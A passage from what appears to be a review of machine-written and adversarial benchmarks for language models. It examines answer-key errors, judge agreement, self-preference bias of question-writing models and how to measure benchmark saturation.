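Li and colleagues write that the improvements hold in every domain, but their translated questions were far easier than the human-written ones. The 40.0% for science is also doubtful, because the best model scores 81% on the human-written science questions in their separate list of accuracies.

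In economics, the only subject where the team tested this, nearly all the difficulty came from the documents. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions without them, the best models made no errors and the median model scored 95%.

Some of the difficulty comes from poor questions. One asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, during the Permian–Triassic extinction, but the recorded answer describes a die-off "10 million years before the main event". Another asks for "a byproduct" of Henry Ford's decision to raise wages. The recorded answer is that his workers could afford to become customers, but lower staff turnover would also be correct.

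Crowdworkers compared the answers with the Wikipedia text and found errors in 7.2% of the history questions, 6.7% in science and 3.3% in economics. Computer science PhD students found errors in 3% of the math questions. Comparing an answer with its source can catch an invented fact but not a second correct answer, so the true rates may be higher. Still, wrong answer keys at these rates can't explain why the best model missed 44% of the history questions. The software searches by topic and doesn't keep or discard the final questions according to whether a model fails them, so wrong keys don't build up as they do in ordinary adversarial collection.

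To test whether the topics were real weaknesses, Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write their own questions on them, with access to Wikipedia. The best model's error rate on these questions was 26.9% in history, 26.8% in science and 13.0% in economics, well below its rate on GPT-4 Turbo's questions. The surprising rankings only partly held up. Google's Gemini Pro normally ranked sixth or seventh of the 17 models. On GPT-4 Turbo's questions, it ranked 15th on Fordism (Ford's system of mass production), 14th on the Permian extinction and 16th in history. On the crowdworkers' questions, it was again 15th on Fordism, but fifth on the extinction and eighth in history. Because the search rewards unexpected rankings, it will sometimes choose a topic where the surprise comes from chance or from how the question-writing model words its questions.

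Li and colleagues consider human checks necessary and write that their method should "complement, not replace" benchmarks made by people.

### Building the data around a known answer

A writer that creates the data can also decide what the answer will be. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSciBench*, used this approach for tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. The solver is an AI agent that receives a question and some data files and has to run its own analysis. The researchers, from the biotech company Genentech and the Korean university KAIST, ran the whole procedure twice, once with Claude Opus 4.8 in every role and once with GPT-5.6 Sol:

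1. The model studies questions from an existing benchmark and analyses from published papers. It then chooses a "concept": a scientific area, a type of data and the skills to test.
2. It plans a "recipe", which specifies whether to reuse, download or simulate the data, how to hide the answer in them, and how to calculate and verify that answer.
3. It runs code to produce the files and the answer, which must be a single exact string, and writes a question that doesn't reveal the method.
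4. The same model tries to solve the task in three separate attempts, without seeing the answer.
5. Acting as judge, the model reads the attempts and decides whether the question and files lead to one answer. If they do, it rates the task easy if all three attempts succeeded, moderate if some did and hard if none did.
6. Unless the task is both verifiable and hard, the model revises the recipe. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row, it changes the concept. It stops after ten rounds at most.
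7. It summarizes what worked and what failed on an "experience card", and consults up to 12 of these cards when it chooses later concepts.

Each run produced 50 tasks per field. A task cost $22 to $58 with Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol, with most of the money spent on building the tasks and attempting to solve them.

A revision made one biology task harder. Before sequencing DNA or RNA, laboratories often attach a short random "barcode" to each molecule and then make many copies. Copies of the same molecule share a barcode, so counting the different barcodes gives the original number of molecules. In the first version, the barcodes contained no errors, so a solver only had to count the different ones. The revised version included barcodes with altered letters, like those that real sequencing machines produce, so a solver had to recognize that a rare barcode almost identical to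 a common one was probably a misreading of it. All three attempts at the revised version counted the misread barcodes as separate molecules.

This is a realistic difficulty, and the writer knows the true number because it put the errors there. But a solver may not be able to work that number out from the files. Two real barcodes can differ by a single letter, and a rare barcode may belong to a rare molecule. The writer is instructed to make sure the data settle every such choice, and the judge is there to check that they do.

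The judge has to tell hard tasks from faulty ones, which is difficult because a wrong answer key makes all three attempts fail and the task then looks hard, as in the earlier label-noise calculation. The judge's instructions are to treat a solver's shortcut as the solver's failure and not as a sign of ambiguity. That is right for the barcode task, but it can also lead the judge to accept a faulty task by blaming the solver.

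Chance failures made some tasks look harder than they were. Opus 4.8 solved 35.0% of its own materials tasks during construction but 62.0% in the final evaluation, apparently of the same tasks. A model that solves a task half the time will still fail three attempts in a row one time in eight. Across ten equally difficult versions, there is a 74% chance that it fails all three attempts on at least one, and the procedure keeps that version.

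### How much harder the tasks were

Kim and colleagues tested ten models on the new tasks and compared the results with those on the human-made benchmarks they started from. They report that average accuracy fell by 22.4 points in computational biology and 25.5 points in materials science when Opus 4.8 wrote the tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them, the drops were 5.7 and 18.1 points.

| Field | Human-made | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.6 Sol |
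|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Clinical imaging | Not comparable | 71.1% | 74.5% |

The biology scores on the human-made benchmark come from a public leaderboard, where six of the ten models ran with different or unknown reasoning settings. The drops were similar for the other four, at about 25 and 6 points. In materials science, Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model, accounts for part of the effect. It fell from 93.7% to 21.3% on Opus 4.8's tasks and 29.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol's. Without it, the average drops are about 20 and 13 points.

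Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol was generally the better solver but wrote the easier tasks, though the evidence that it is the better solver is weak. The two models nearly tied on the human-made benchmarks, at 91.7% and 90.4% in biology and 96.3% and 96.0% in materials science. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly led only on Opus 4.8's tasks, which the procedure had selected because Opus 4.8 failed them. It was slightly behind on its own tasks.

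| Solver | Opus 4.8's tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| Average of the eight models that wrote neither set | 65.3% | 74.1% |

Opus 4.8's tasks were also almost nine points harder for the eight other models, so the difference between the two writers is real. But it doesn't show that a weaker solver can write a harder test, since the two may be about equally strong solvers.

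### Newer models, or just different ones

Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the tasks Opus 4.8 wrote, and GPT-6 Astra scored 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. Kim and colleagues take these gaps as a sign of how quickly a fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve. But each older model was also the target model for its own tasks, which lowers its score relative to other models' scores.

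The other company's tasks give a fairer comparison because neither the old model nor the new one was the target. On those tasks, Opus 5 gained 6.6 points over Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra gained 3.3 over GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, selection accounts for about two-thirds of Opus 5's gain on its own company's tasks and more than three-quarters of GPT-6 Astra's.

The estimate for Opus is less certain because Opus 4.8 already scored 82.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, which left Opus 5 less room to improve. Opus 5 eliminated 52% of Opus 4.8's errors on Opus 4.8's own tasks and 37% on GPT-5.6 Sol's. By this measure, selection explains only about a quarter of Opus 5's 19.5-point gain. GPT-6 Astra eliminated 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on GPT-5.6 Sol's own tasks and 15% on Opus 4.8's, so selection still explains most of its gain. That could be an overestimate if some of Opus 4.8's tasks are faulty, because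 then even a much better model could not score far above 80% on them.

### Quality ratings from the models that wrote the tasks

Kim and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of the human-made and machine-written tasks from 1 to 5 on verifiability, usefulness and fitness. Verifiability meant that the answer was clear and could be checked, usefulness that the task would matter in real research, and fitness that it required an agent to plan, use tools and interpret results. Each score is the average of the two models' ratings.

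| Field | Rating | Human-made | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | Verifiability | 2.43 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| | All three criteria | 3.18 | 3.93 | 4.28 |
| Materials science | Verifiability | 4.76 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| | All three criteria | 2.54 | 3.87 | 4.06 |
| Clinical imaging | Verifiability | 2.38 | 2.99 | 3.60 |
| | All three criteria | 2.23 | 3.07 | 4.02 |

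The machine-written tasks have the higher overall average in every field, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the added difficulty did not reduce quality. In materials science, the human-made questions are short tasks about using a software package. The judges gave them only 1.49 for usefulness and 1.39 for fitness, which lowered their average, but considered their answers much easier to check than those of the machine-written tasks. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from ambiguity in the machine-written tasks.

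The same concern applies to the comparison between the two writers. Opus 4.8's tasks were harder than GPT-5.6 Sol's in all three fields, but also less verifiable. Opus 4.8 itself rated its own tasks as less verifiable, so a judge's preference for its own work alone doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Opus 4.8's biology tasks 2.71, below the 3 that the scale defines as "acceptable".

The ratings are a poor measure of ambiguity, though. The human-made biology questions received 2.43 for verifiability, but they can hardly be that ambiguous, because GPT-6 Astra gives the recorded answer to 98% of them. The judges probably marked them down for missing information, since many of the questions require outside databases and the judges could open the files but not run code or search the web.

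A task can also score high for fitness without being worth doing. GPT-5.6 Sol's materials tasks scored 4.71 for fitness but 3.56 for usefulness. In one of them, the solver has to work out from nine files which test report, calibration record and coordinate system apply, then give one component of a stress measurement to 12 decimal places.

The two judges ranked the tasks in a similar order, with correlations of 0.74 for verifiability, 0.84 for usefulness and 0.87 for fitness. Agreement on verifiability was lowest in materials science (0.57), where it matters most. Two models can agree because they overlook the same flaws. Kim and colleagues report no human review of the tasks, the answers or the ratings.

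The solvers' results offer a better check on the answer keys. When a key is wrong, a strong model from another company will rarely give the same wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra reached Opus 4.8's recorded answer in 81.0% of attempts in biology, 87.3% in materials science and 74.2% in imaging. Wrong keys therefore probably affect no more than 19%, 13% and 26% of those tasks, and the true shares could be much lower, because some of the failures must be the solver's own mistakes. For GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, Claude Opus 5's results give limits of 11%, 7% and 15%. Only experts in each field could say how many of the failures are due to flawed tasks.

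### What agreement between judges is worth

A panel of different models should be more reliable than a model judging tasks it wrote itself. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) studied such a panel on 45 prompts that tested reasoning, tool use and following instructions. A model altered each prompt until a small target model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave an answer that the panel judged a failure. Three larger models made up the panel and compared each answer with a written description of correct behavior. A fourth model settled disagreements.

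The judges were unanimous on 38 of the 45 failures. They split on two of the 15 failures in tool use, five of the 15 in following instructions, and none of the 15 in reasoning. Khandelwal reports that pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but those percentages fit a sample of 30 prompts. The vote counts for all 45 imply agreement between 87% and 91%.

High agreement means little when almost every verdict is the same. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

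*κ* = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

where *Pₒ* is how often two judges agree and *Pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each one chooses "fail". One judge chose "fail" for 44 of the 45 answers and another for 42. They agreed on 41, or 91.1%, but two judges voting at random at those rates would agree 91.4% of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero. Khandelwal also found values just below zero for all three pairs.

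The judges cast seven "pass" votes, each on a different answer, so no two judges doubted the same failure. With so few "pass" votes, this could easily be chance, but it gives no evidence that the judges can recognize a false failure. Such evidence would also be hard to find in this sample, because it contains only failures that the procedure had already confirmed. A better test would include correct answers and check whether the judges pass them.

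Even a reliable panel's verdicts depend on the description it works from. One prompt asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. Under the description, the explanation must not break the three-sentence limit, so the panel recorded a longer answer as a failure, with one judge dissenting. A person could reasonably read the prompt as a request for a three-sentence summary and a separate explanation. Khandelwal wrote the descriptions and acknowledges that no independent raters checked them.

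### New wording or harder work

A model can avoid inventing answers from scratch by staying close to a question that already has one. In *ArenaBencher* (2025), a model receives a benchmark question with its answer and writes reworded versions, with their answers, that test the same skill at a similar difficulty. Rewording can reveal whether a model has memorized the original, but it doesn't make the task require more skill.

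Chen and colleagues compared small edits with more thorough rewriting, using the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tested five models that had not helped write the new problems.

| Version of the test | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 77% | 90% |
| Fixed list of edits, including inserted characters | 52% | 70% |
| A model writes new tasks without feedback | 93% | 100% |
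| The same, with feedback from solvers | 59% | 82% |
| The model also revises its own writing procedure | 23% | 54% |

Without feedback, the writer made the test easier, and three of the five models got everything right. It evidently couldn't judge how hard its tasks were until other models had tried them. The fixed edits lowered scores by 25 points on average, even though they weren't meant to require more mathematics. The models may have memorized some of the original problems or been confused by the inserted characters.

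The full method lowered scores much further, but harder mathematics was not the only reason. In one original problem, the solver counts the ways to place chips on a 5-by-5 grid so that no more can be added. The final version uses a 3-by-5 grid and adds a rule that excludes arrangements touching any of four marked squares. The solver has to follow more instructions but has far fewer arrangements to count, 14 instead of 902.

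Stricter rules about answer format were the most common change in the programming tasks, at 91%, and tied for the most common in the mathematics tasks, at 70%. Such rules can make a capable model appear to fail. In the first round of programming tasks, 121 of 180 results failed because of formatting, such as an added explanation. When the software clarified how to mark the answer, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 30% to 95%, and GPT-5.4's from 26% to 59%. Later rounds added real difficulty but also more format rules.

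A limit on response length may also have lowered the mathematics scores. Each response could use at most 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and Kimi-K2.5's average rose from about 14,000 on the original problems to 29,000 on the final ones. With an average so close to the limit, some responses probably hit it before reaching an answer. Chen and colleagues present the longer responses as evidence that the problems require more reasoning. That may be true, but a response cut off by the limit isn't evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

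Faulty tasks are another possible cause. The stronger model that audited the final programming tasks also audited the mathematics tasks, and again only 70% met all its criteria. As many as nine of the 30 problems may therefore have been unsound, too easy to solve by a shortcut, or paired with an unreliable checker.

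## Human-written and machine-written questions compared on the same task

The human-written and machine-written tests compared so far have usually differed in other ways besides who wrote them. A few studies have removed some of these differences by giving people and models the same passages, the same instructions or the same model to fool.

### Two reading tests, written again by a model

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests originally written by crowdworkers. DROP questions require counting, comparison or arithmetic with the numbers in a passage. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and each passage comes in three slightly edited versions. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version,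 the guitar is destroyed too, which changes the answer to whether he could play it after the fire.

The crowdworkers' instructions worked poorly as prompts. With the CondaQA instructions, only a quarter of the model's questions were valid. The team then wrote new prompts that split the work into small steps, had the model write eight questions per passage, and filtered them with further calls to the model. In final samples of over 100 questions each, one researcher on the team judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The same prompts had scored 81.2% and 100% on samples of 16 during development, so the small samples overstated their quality.

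The human questions had flaws too. Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students compared human and machine versions, shown in random order. They judged 64.5% of the machine's CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones. For DROP, they judged 81.2% of the machine's questions and 78.1% of the human ones valid. By this measure, the model followed the guidelines about as well as the crowdworkers had.

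Gill and colleagues also report that the researchers generally preferred the machine's edits, but the margins are small. The researchers compared 31 or 32 pairs of each kind. Judging from the percentages, they preferred the machine's edit 10 to 6 when the edit paraphrased a negation and 12 to 11 when it changed what was negated, with ties in the rest. They preferred the human edit 11 to 6 when it added a reasoning step to a DROP question. The machine's lead grows if pairs with an invalid machine edit are excluded, but that comparison still counts invalid human edits.

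### How much easier the machine's questions were

For the difficulty test, the team kept only machine questions that one researcher had judged valid and that at least two of three crowdworkers answered the same way. In the table, the DROP figures measure word overlap between the model's answer and the recorded answer. The CondaQA figures are the share of questions that a model answered correctly for all four versions of the passage.

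| Model | DROP, human / machine | CondaQA bundles in one chat, human / machine | CondaQA bundles in separate chats, human / machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the writer) | 59.3 / 81.8 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 27.9 / 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 / 84.8 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 20.9 / 34.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 / 90.9 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 39.5 / 40.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 / 74.6 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 27.9 / 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 / 75.8 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 25.6 / 25.6 |

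GPT-4o's 23-point gap on DROP exaggerates the difference between human and machine question writers. The human questions came from a subset for which people had also written edits, and that subset is unusually hard, which the team could not explain. GPT-4o scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full human test set, so the machine-written questions were about as hard for it as ordinary DROP questions. DROP's human writers also had to write questions that the BiDAF model answered incorrectly, while GPT-4-Turbo did not have to beat any model.

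CondaQA gives a fairer comparison, because the two models also tested on the full human-written development set scored about the same on it as on the sample. On single questions about the unedited passages, the five models averaged 74.1% on the human-written version and 80.9% on the machine-written one.

One passage shows one way the machine-written questions were easier. It describes Sigma Octantis, the south pole star, as more than one degree from the pole and barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question was whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star on a cloudless night to find their direction to within one degree, which requires a reader to consider both its faintness and its position. GPT-4-Turbo's question was whether the star would be reliable under cloudy or light-polluted skies, which requires considering only its faintness. Human-written questions averaged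 27 words, compared with 18 for machine-written ones.

Llama-3.3-70B was the main exception. It solved 51.2% of the human-written bundles, the most of any model, but 36.4% of the machine-written ones, the fewest. Gill and colleagues conclude that machine-written tests cannot reliably replace human ones even for ranking models. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the machine-written questions were easier. Each version had only about 44 bundles, so one bundle changes a score by more than two percentage points. When each passage gets its own chat, Llama's drop almost disappears and o3-mini leads on both versions. On DROP, all five models rank in the same order on the human and machine questions.

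The study by Gill and colleagues covers only two datasets and one question writer, GPT-4-Turbo from April 2024. A larger limitation for adversarial collection is that the model received no feedback on how solvers did on its questions, so the study tests how well a model follows written guidelines. In AutoSciBench, where the writer did get such feedback, Kim and colleagues found the machine's tasks harder than the human-made ones. Gill and colleagues considered rewriting their prompts until the questions were hard enough, but expected this to require a lot of human checking. They also suspect that their step-by-step prompts, which made the questions valid, may have made them easier.

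### Questions drawn from documents

Results were more favorable when the aim was to match a human test's scores. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human questions. A model listed the topics in each passage and wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the passage. A model also reworded the human questions as needed so that they made sense on their own.

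Multiple-choice questions combined from five writer models ranked the tested models in almost the same order as the human-written questions did (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is the same order). The models' accuracies on the two sets matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.74. This correlation varied widely by writer model, from 0.82 for Llama-4-Maverick to 0.28 for GPT-4.1-mini, whose questions were so easy that every model scored near 100%.

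Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings hold for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but the rank correlation for open-ended questions was only 0.61. Even the 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because the models ranged from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and almost any reasonable test would rank most of them correctly. Telling apart two models of similar strength is harder, and Majurski and Matuszek say that their method is not yet suitable for the best models.

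Here the machine's questions were longer than the human ones, and the longest tended to be the easiest. The machine writers were told to make each question clear without its passage, and some added so much detail that they gave away part of the answer. In CondaQA the machine's questions were shorter and also easier, so length alone does not reliably predict difficulty.

The researchers also had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, write questions from six textbooks to imitate part of MMLU-Pro, a human-made test of academic subjects. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83. They read 120 of the questions and found 111 fully correct. One rejected answer said the protective film on stainless steel is chromium oxide, while the textbook mentions only "an oxide layer". That answer is chemically correct, so their error rate partly measures fidelity to the textbook.

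If an adversarial round kept only the questions that a 90% accurate model fails, an error rate of 7.5% (nine in 120) would rise to about 45%.

### When a model takes its own test

A writer model could have an advantage on its own questions. It might use topics and wording it handles well, or record a wrong answer and repeat it when solving the question. Gill and colleagues' results show little sign of this for GPT-4-Turbo. It scored 22.5 points higher on the DROP questions it wrote than on the human-written ones, and the other four models scored an average of 20.4 points higher.

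Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, measured the advantage directly. Six models each wrote test data for six datasets, on tasks such as identifying what a user wants or marking the names in a text. The "bias factor" of a model is

(its lead over the average model on its own data) − (its average lead on the other models' data).

A model that leads by ten points on its own data and by six on other data has a bias factor of 0.04. The average bias factor ranged from slightly below zero for the two Llama models to 0.061 for Mixtral-8x7B.

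Maheshwari and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that small models are biased toward their own data and large ones are not. The average they give for Llama-3-70B, −0.095, is actually the sum of its six results. The true average is about −0.016, compared with −0.038 for the smaller Llama. With this correction, the larger model did relatively better on its own data in both the Llama and GPT families. Only the Mixtral pair fits the conclusion, and Mixtral-8x7B's average would fall by half without one dataset of sentences from tweets and news.

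### Wrong answers the writer repeats

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, found a clearer effect and traced its causes. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of seven models, then compared this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-made one. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own test, by 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for general knowledge and language. If the seven models average 60%, a difference of 0.103 is about six percentage points.

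To find the cause, they changed one part of a test at a time.

| What came from the model being tested | Rise in ratio, mathematics | Rise in ratio, language |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Most of the advantage comes from the answer key, because a model marked against its own answers gets credit for a wrong answer whenever the key contains the same mistake. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they overlap. The second row is less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions, which people should have done.

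In an adversarial round, if a model writes a question with a wrong answer and is also the target, it may repeat that answer, and the software then discards the question as too easy. If the target is a different model that answers correctly, the software keeps the question because the target's answer doesn't match the writer's. The finished test then penalizes the target for its correct answer and gives the writer credit for its error.

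Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to have several models write the questions. The models reword one another's questions, and each reconsiders its answers after seeing the others' answers. The software then gives less weight to tests whose results disagree with the combined test. Together these steps raised the average correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but they can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

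### Questions a model can't answer, or can answer too well

A model that writes questions could also try to catch bad answer keys by answering its own questions without seeing the key. Balepur, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) with 16 models and 3,443 pairs of questions and answers. They gave each model only an answer, asked it for a matching question, and then had it answer that question.

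Given the answer 488, GPT-4 generated a question about the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered it with 77. Claude Opus, given "127 countries", generated a question about how many United Nations members have no veto in the Security Council, then correctly answered 188. Opus answered its own invalid question correctly in 33% of cases. The models therefore often had the information needed to detect that the question was wrong.

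The weakness was mainly with numbers. When the answer was a name or other text, models were usually slightly better at writing a matching question than at answering a human-written one, but they were much worse when it was a number, by more than 80 percentage points for some models. The failed questions often combined several steps of arithmetic, while valid ones usually needed one step or a single fact. Letting the model run code, as BenchEvolver does, would easily fix some of this today.

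When a model checks its own questions and its second answer differs from the answer key, the question may be faulty, or it may be sound but hard. Better arithmetic doesn't remove this ambiguity. Discarding every such question removes many wrong keys, but also the hard questions that an adversarial round needs. Keeping the hard questions requires another check, such as a program, a source document or a person.

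### Grading and family resemblance

A model's advantage on a test it wrote grows if it also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English. Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

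Xu and colleagues measured the bias as the difference between the rank a model gave itself and the average rank the other two models gave it. The bias was 0.26 places for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude. When independent software graded the translations, it fell to 0.12, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from grading, while most of GPT-4.1's came from writing the texts. Telling the models to vary their topics, styles and sentence lengths did not remove the bias. The effect may be much smaller in widely used languages, where Xu and colleagues say all three models translate almost perfectly and the bias is hard to measure.

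Machine-written queries may also favor models related to the one that wrote them. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied a search engine test with 51 queries written by humans, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older Google model. Search systems generally scored higher on the machine-written queries. Systems built on GPT models seemed to gain most from GPT-4's queries, though the ranking of systems stayed moderately to highly similar to the ranking on human queries.

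The evidence for this family effect is weak, because it comes from plots of results from only 18 queries and the study's statistical model did not test for it. The study did test whether GPT-4 as a judge favored GPT-based systems, and found a small effect on one of two scoring measures. If the family effect is real, testing a machine-written benchmark on models from the same family as the one that wrote it will make the benchmark look easier than it is for other models.

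### Variety and cost

Models do not always write more varied examples than people, although WANLI used a model to write its examples because crowdworkers tend to repeat themselves. Majurski and Matuszek measured how similar the questions in each set were to one another. Most models' questions came close to the human ones in variety, but those from GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models, were noticeably more repetitive. In Xu and colleagues' study, texts from all three models had a narrower vocabulary than human-written texts in Aymara and Bemba. Of Gemini's texts, 22.3% contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gill and colleagues did not measure variety.

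Machines save the most money on writing the questions. Gill and colleagues report that using the model cost orders of magnitude less than crowdsourcing. Majurski and Matuszek spent about $16 on an average run with GPT-4.1, which covered writing the test and giving it to other models.

Human checking can use up much of that saving. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to the machine's questions, or about $1.40 each. Three answers per question would cost $4.20, about four times what Kiela and colleagues estimated for writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example. The tasks and pay rates differ, but machine-written questions are cheap only if checking them is cheap too. A member of Gill's team also read 421 questions and 926 edits while developing the prompts.

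### People and a model against the same classifier

Unlike these studies, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) had people and a model try to fool the same target, a classifier that labels personal stories as true or made up. For the study, 330 people each rewrote one story, and Llama 3.3 made 330 attempts at the same task. The rewritten story had to keep its meaning but get the opposite label. The writer could try up to ten times and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each try, much as on Dynabench.

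| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up story passes as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True story passes as made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Average tries to reach the largest change in confidence | 4.45 | 3.04 |

Across both kinds of story, people succeeded about 52% of the time and the model about 54%. But more than 95% of the model's successes were made-up stories that passed as true. A dataset of those successes would contain almost no true stories that the classifier judged to be made up, although people could produce that mistake about half the time. The model was clearly faster only for made-up stories, where it needed 2.39 tries and people needed 4.21.

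A separate group of 349 people judged whether each rewritten story still fit a short summary of the original. They judged that Llama's versions fit about as well as the originals, but that the human versions fit less well. The team therefore excluded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human rewrites, and none of Llama's, from the success rates above. Before the ratings, the team had also removed 52 of Llama's 330 attempts because they included a version that was too short.

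The experiment used one classifier and one open model, and its writers changed existing stories whose true label was already known. They did not have to invent a question or supply its answer, so the result is of little use for understanding the wrong answer keys in other machine-written rounds. It does suggest that a machine writer's low success rate is weak evidence that a target model is reliable. Anyone who had tested this classifier with Llama alone would have concluded that it almost never mistakes a true story for a made-up one.

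## How long adversarial benchmarks last

When Facebook launched Dynabench in 2020, it wrote that the process "cannot saturate". It repeated the claim the next year when it announced Ma and colleagues' Dynaboard, writing that its benchmarks "won't saturate". Testing that claim requires a definition of saturation. One definition is that models pass the human score, as they did on GLUE, but many newer tests have no reliable human score, and two models that both beat it may still differ a great deal.

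### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, ask whether a benchmark can still tell the best models apart. They take the gap between the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best model's score, *s*₅, and divide it by the noise to be expected in a test of *n* questions:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, where SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*].

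The saturation index is then

*S* = exp(−*R*²).

It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

Suppose the best model scores 94% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, which gives a standard error of 0.068. *R* is then 0.59 and *S* is 0.71, just inside the "high" range. With the same scores on 10,000 questions, *R* would be 1.05 and *S* would be 0.34.

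The formula divides by √*n*, whereas the usual standard error divides by *n*. With the usual formula, the four-point gap on 1,000 questions is 3.3 standard errors wide, which most researchers would accept as good evidence that the models differ. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise get very low values just because of their size. When they tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

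Their five case studies show how much this matters. The last column gives the same gap in ordinary standard errors, calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Saturation index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
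| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

LiveBench and Math-500 could no longer separate the top five models by either measure. LiveCodeBench has a "high" index, but an ordinary test would probably still distinguish the best model on it from the fifth-best.

The leading models' scores were bunched together on both Math-500 and LiveBench. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so they had almost no room to improve. On LiveBench, a mixed test that its makers update regularly, the best model scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the leading models are bunched together well below the maximum score, as on LiveBench. A new type of model could pull ahead on a stagnant benchmark and make it useful again.

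The index doesn't distinguish between the two conditions because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models bunched at 40% would give as high an index as five bunched at 99%.

Faulty questions can also cause stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models kept failing in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had tests that rejected correct programs. Adversarial benchmarks are especially prone to this because they accumulate wrong answer keys, which lower the score even a perfect model can reach.

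### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the saturation index for 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, DROP, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI. They found most of the 60 in 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Saturation was high in 29 benchmarks and very high in 14 of those 29. Every index would be lower with the usual standard error, so 29 is an upper estimate.

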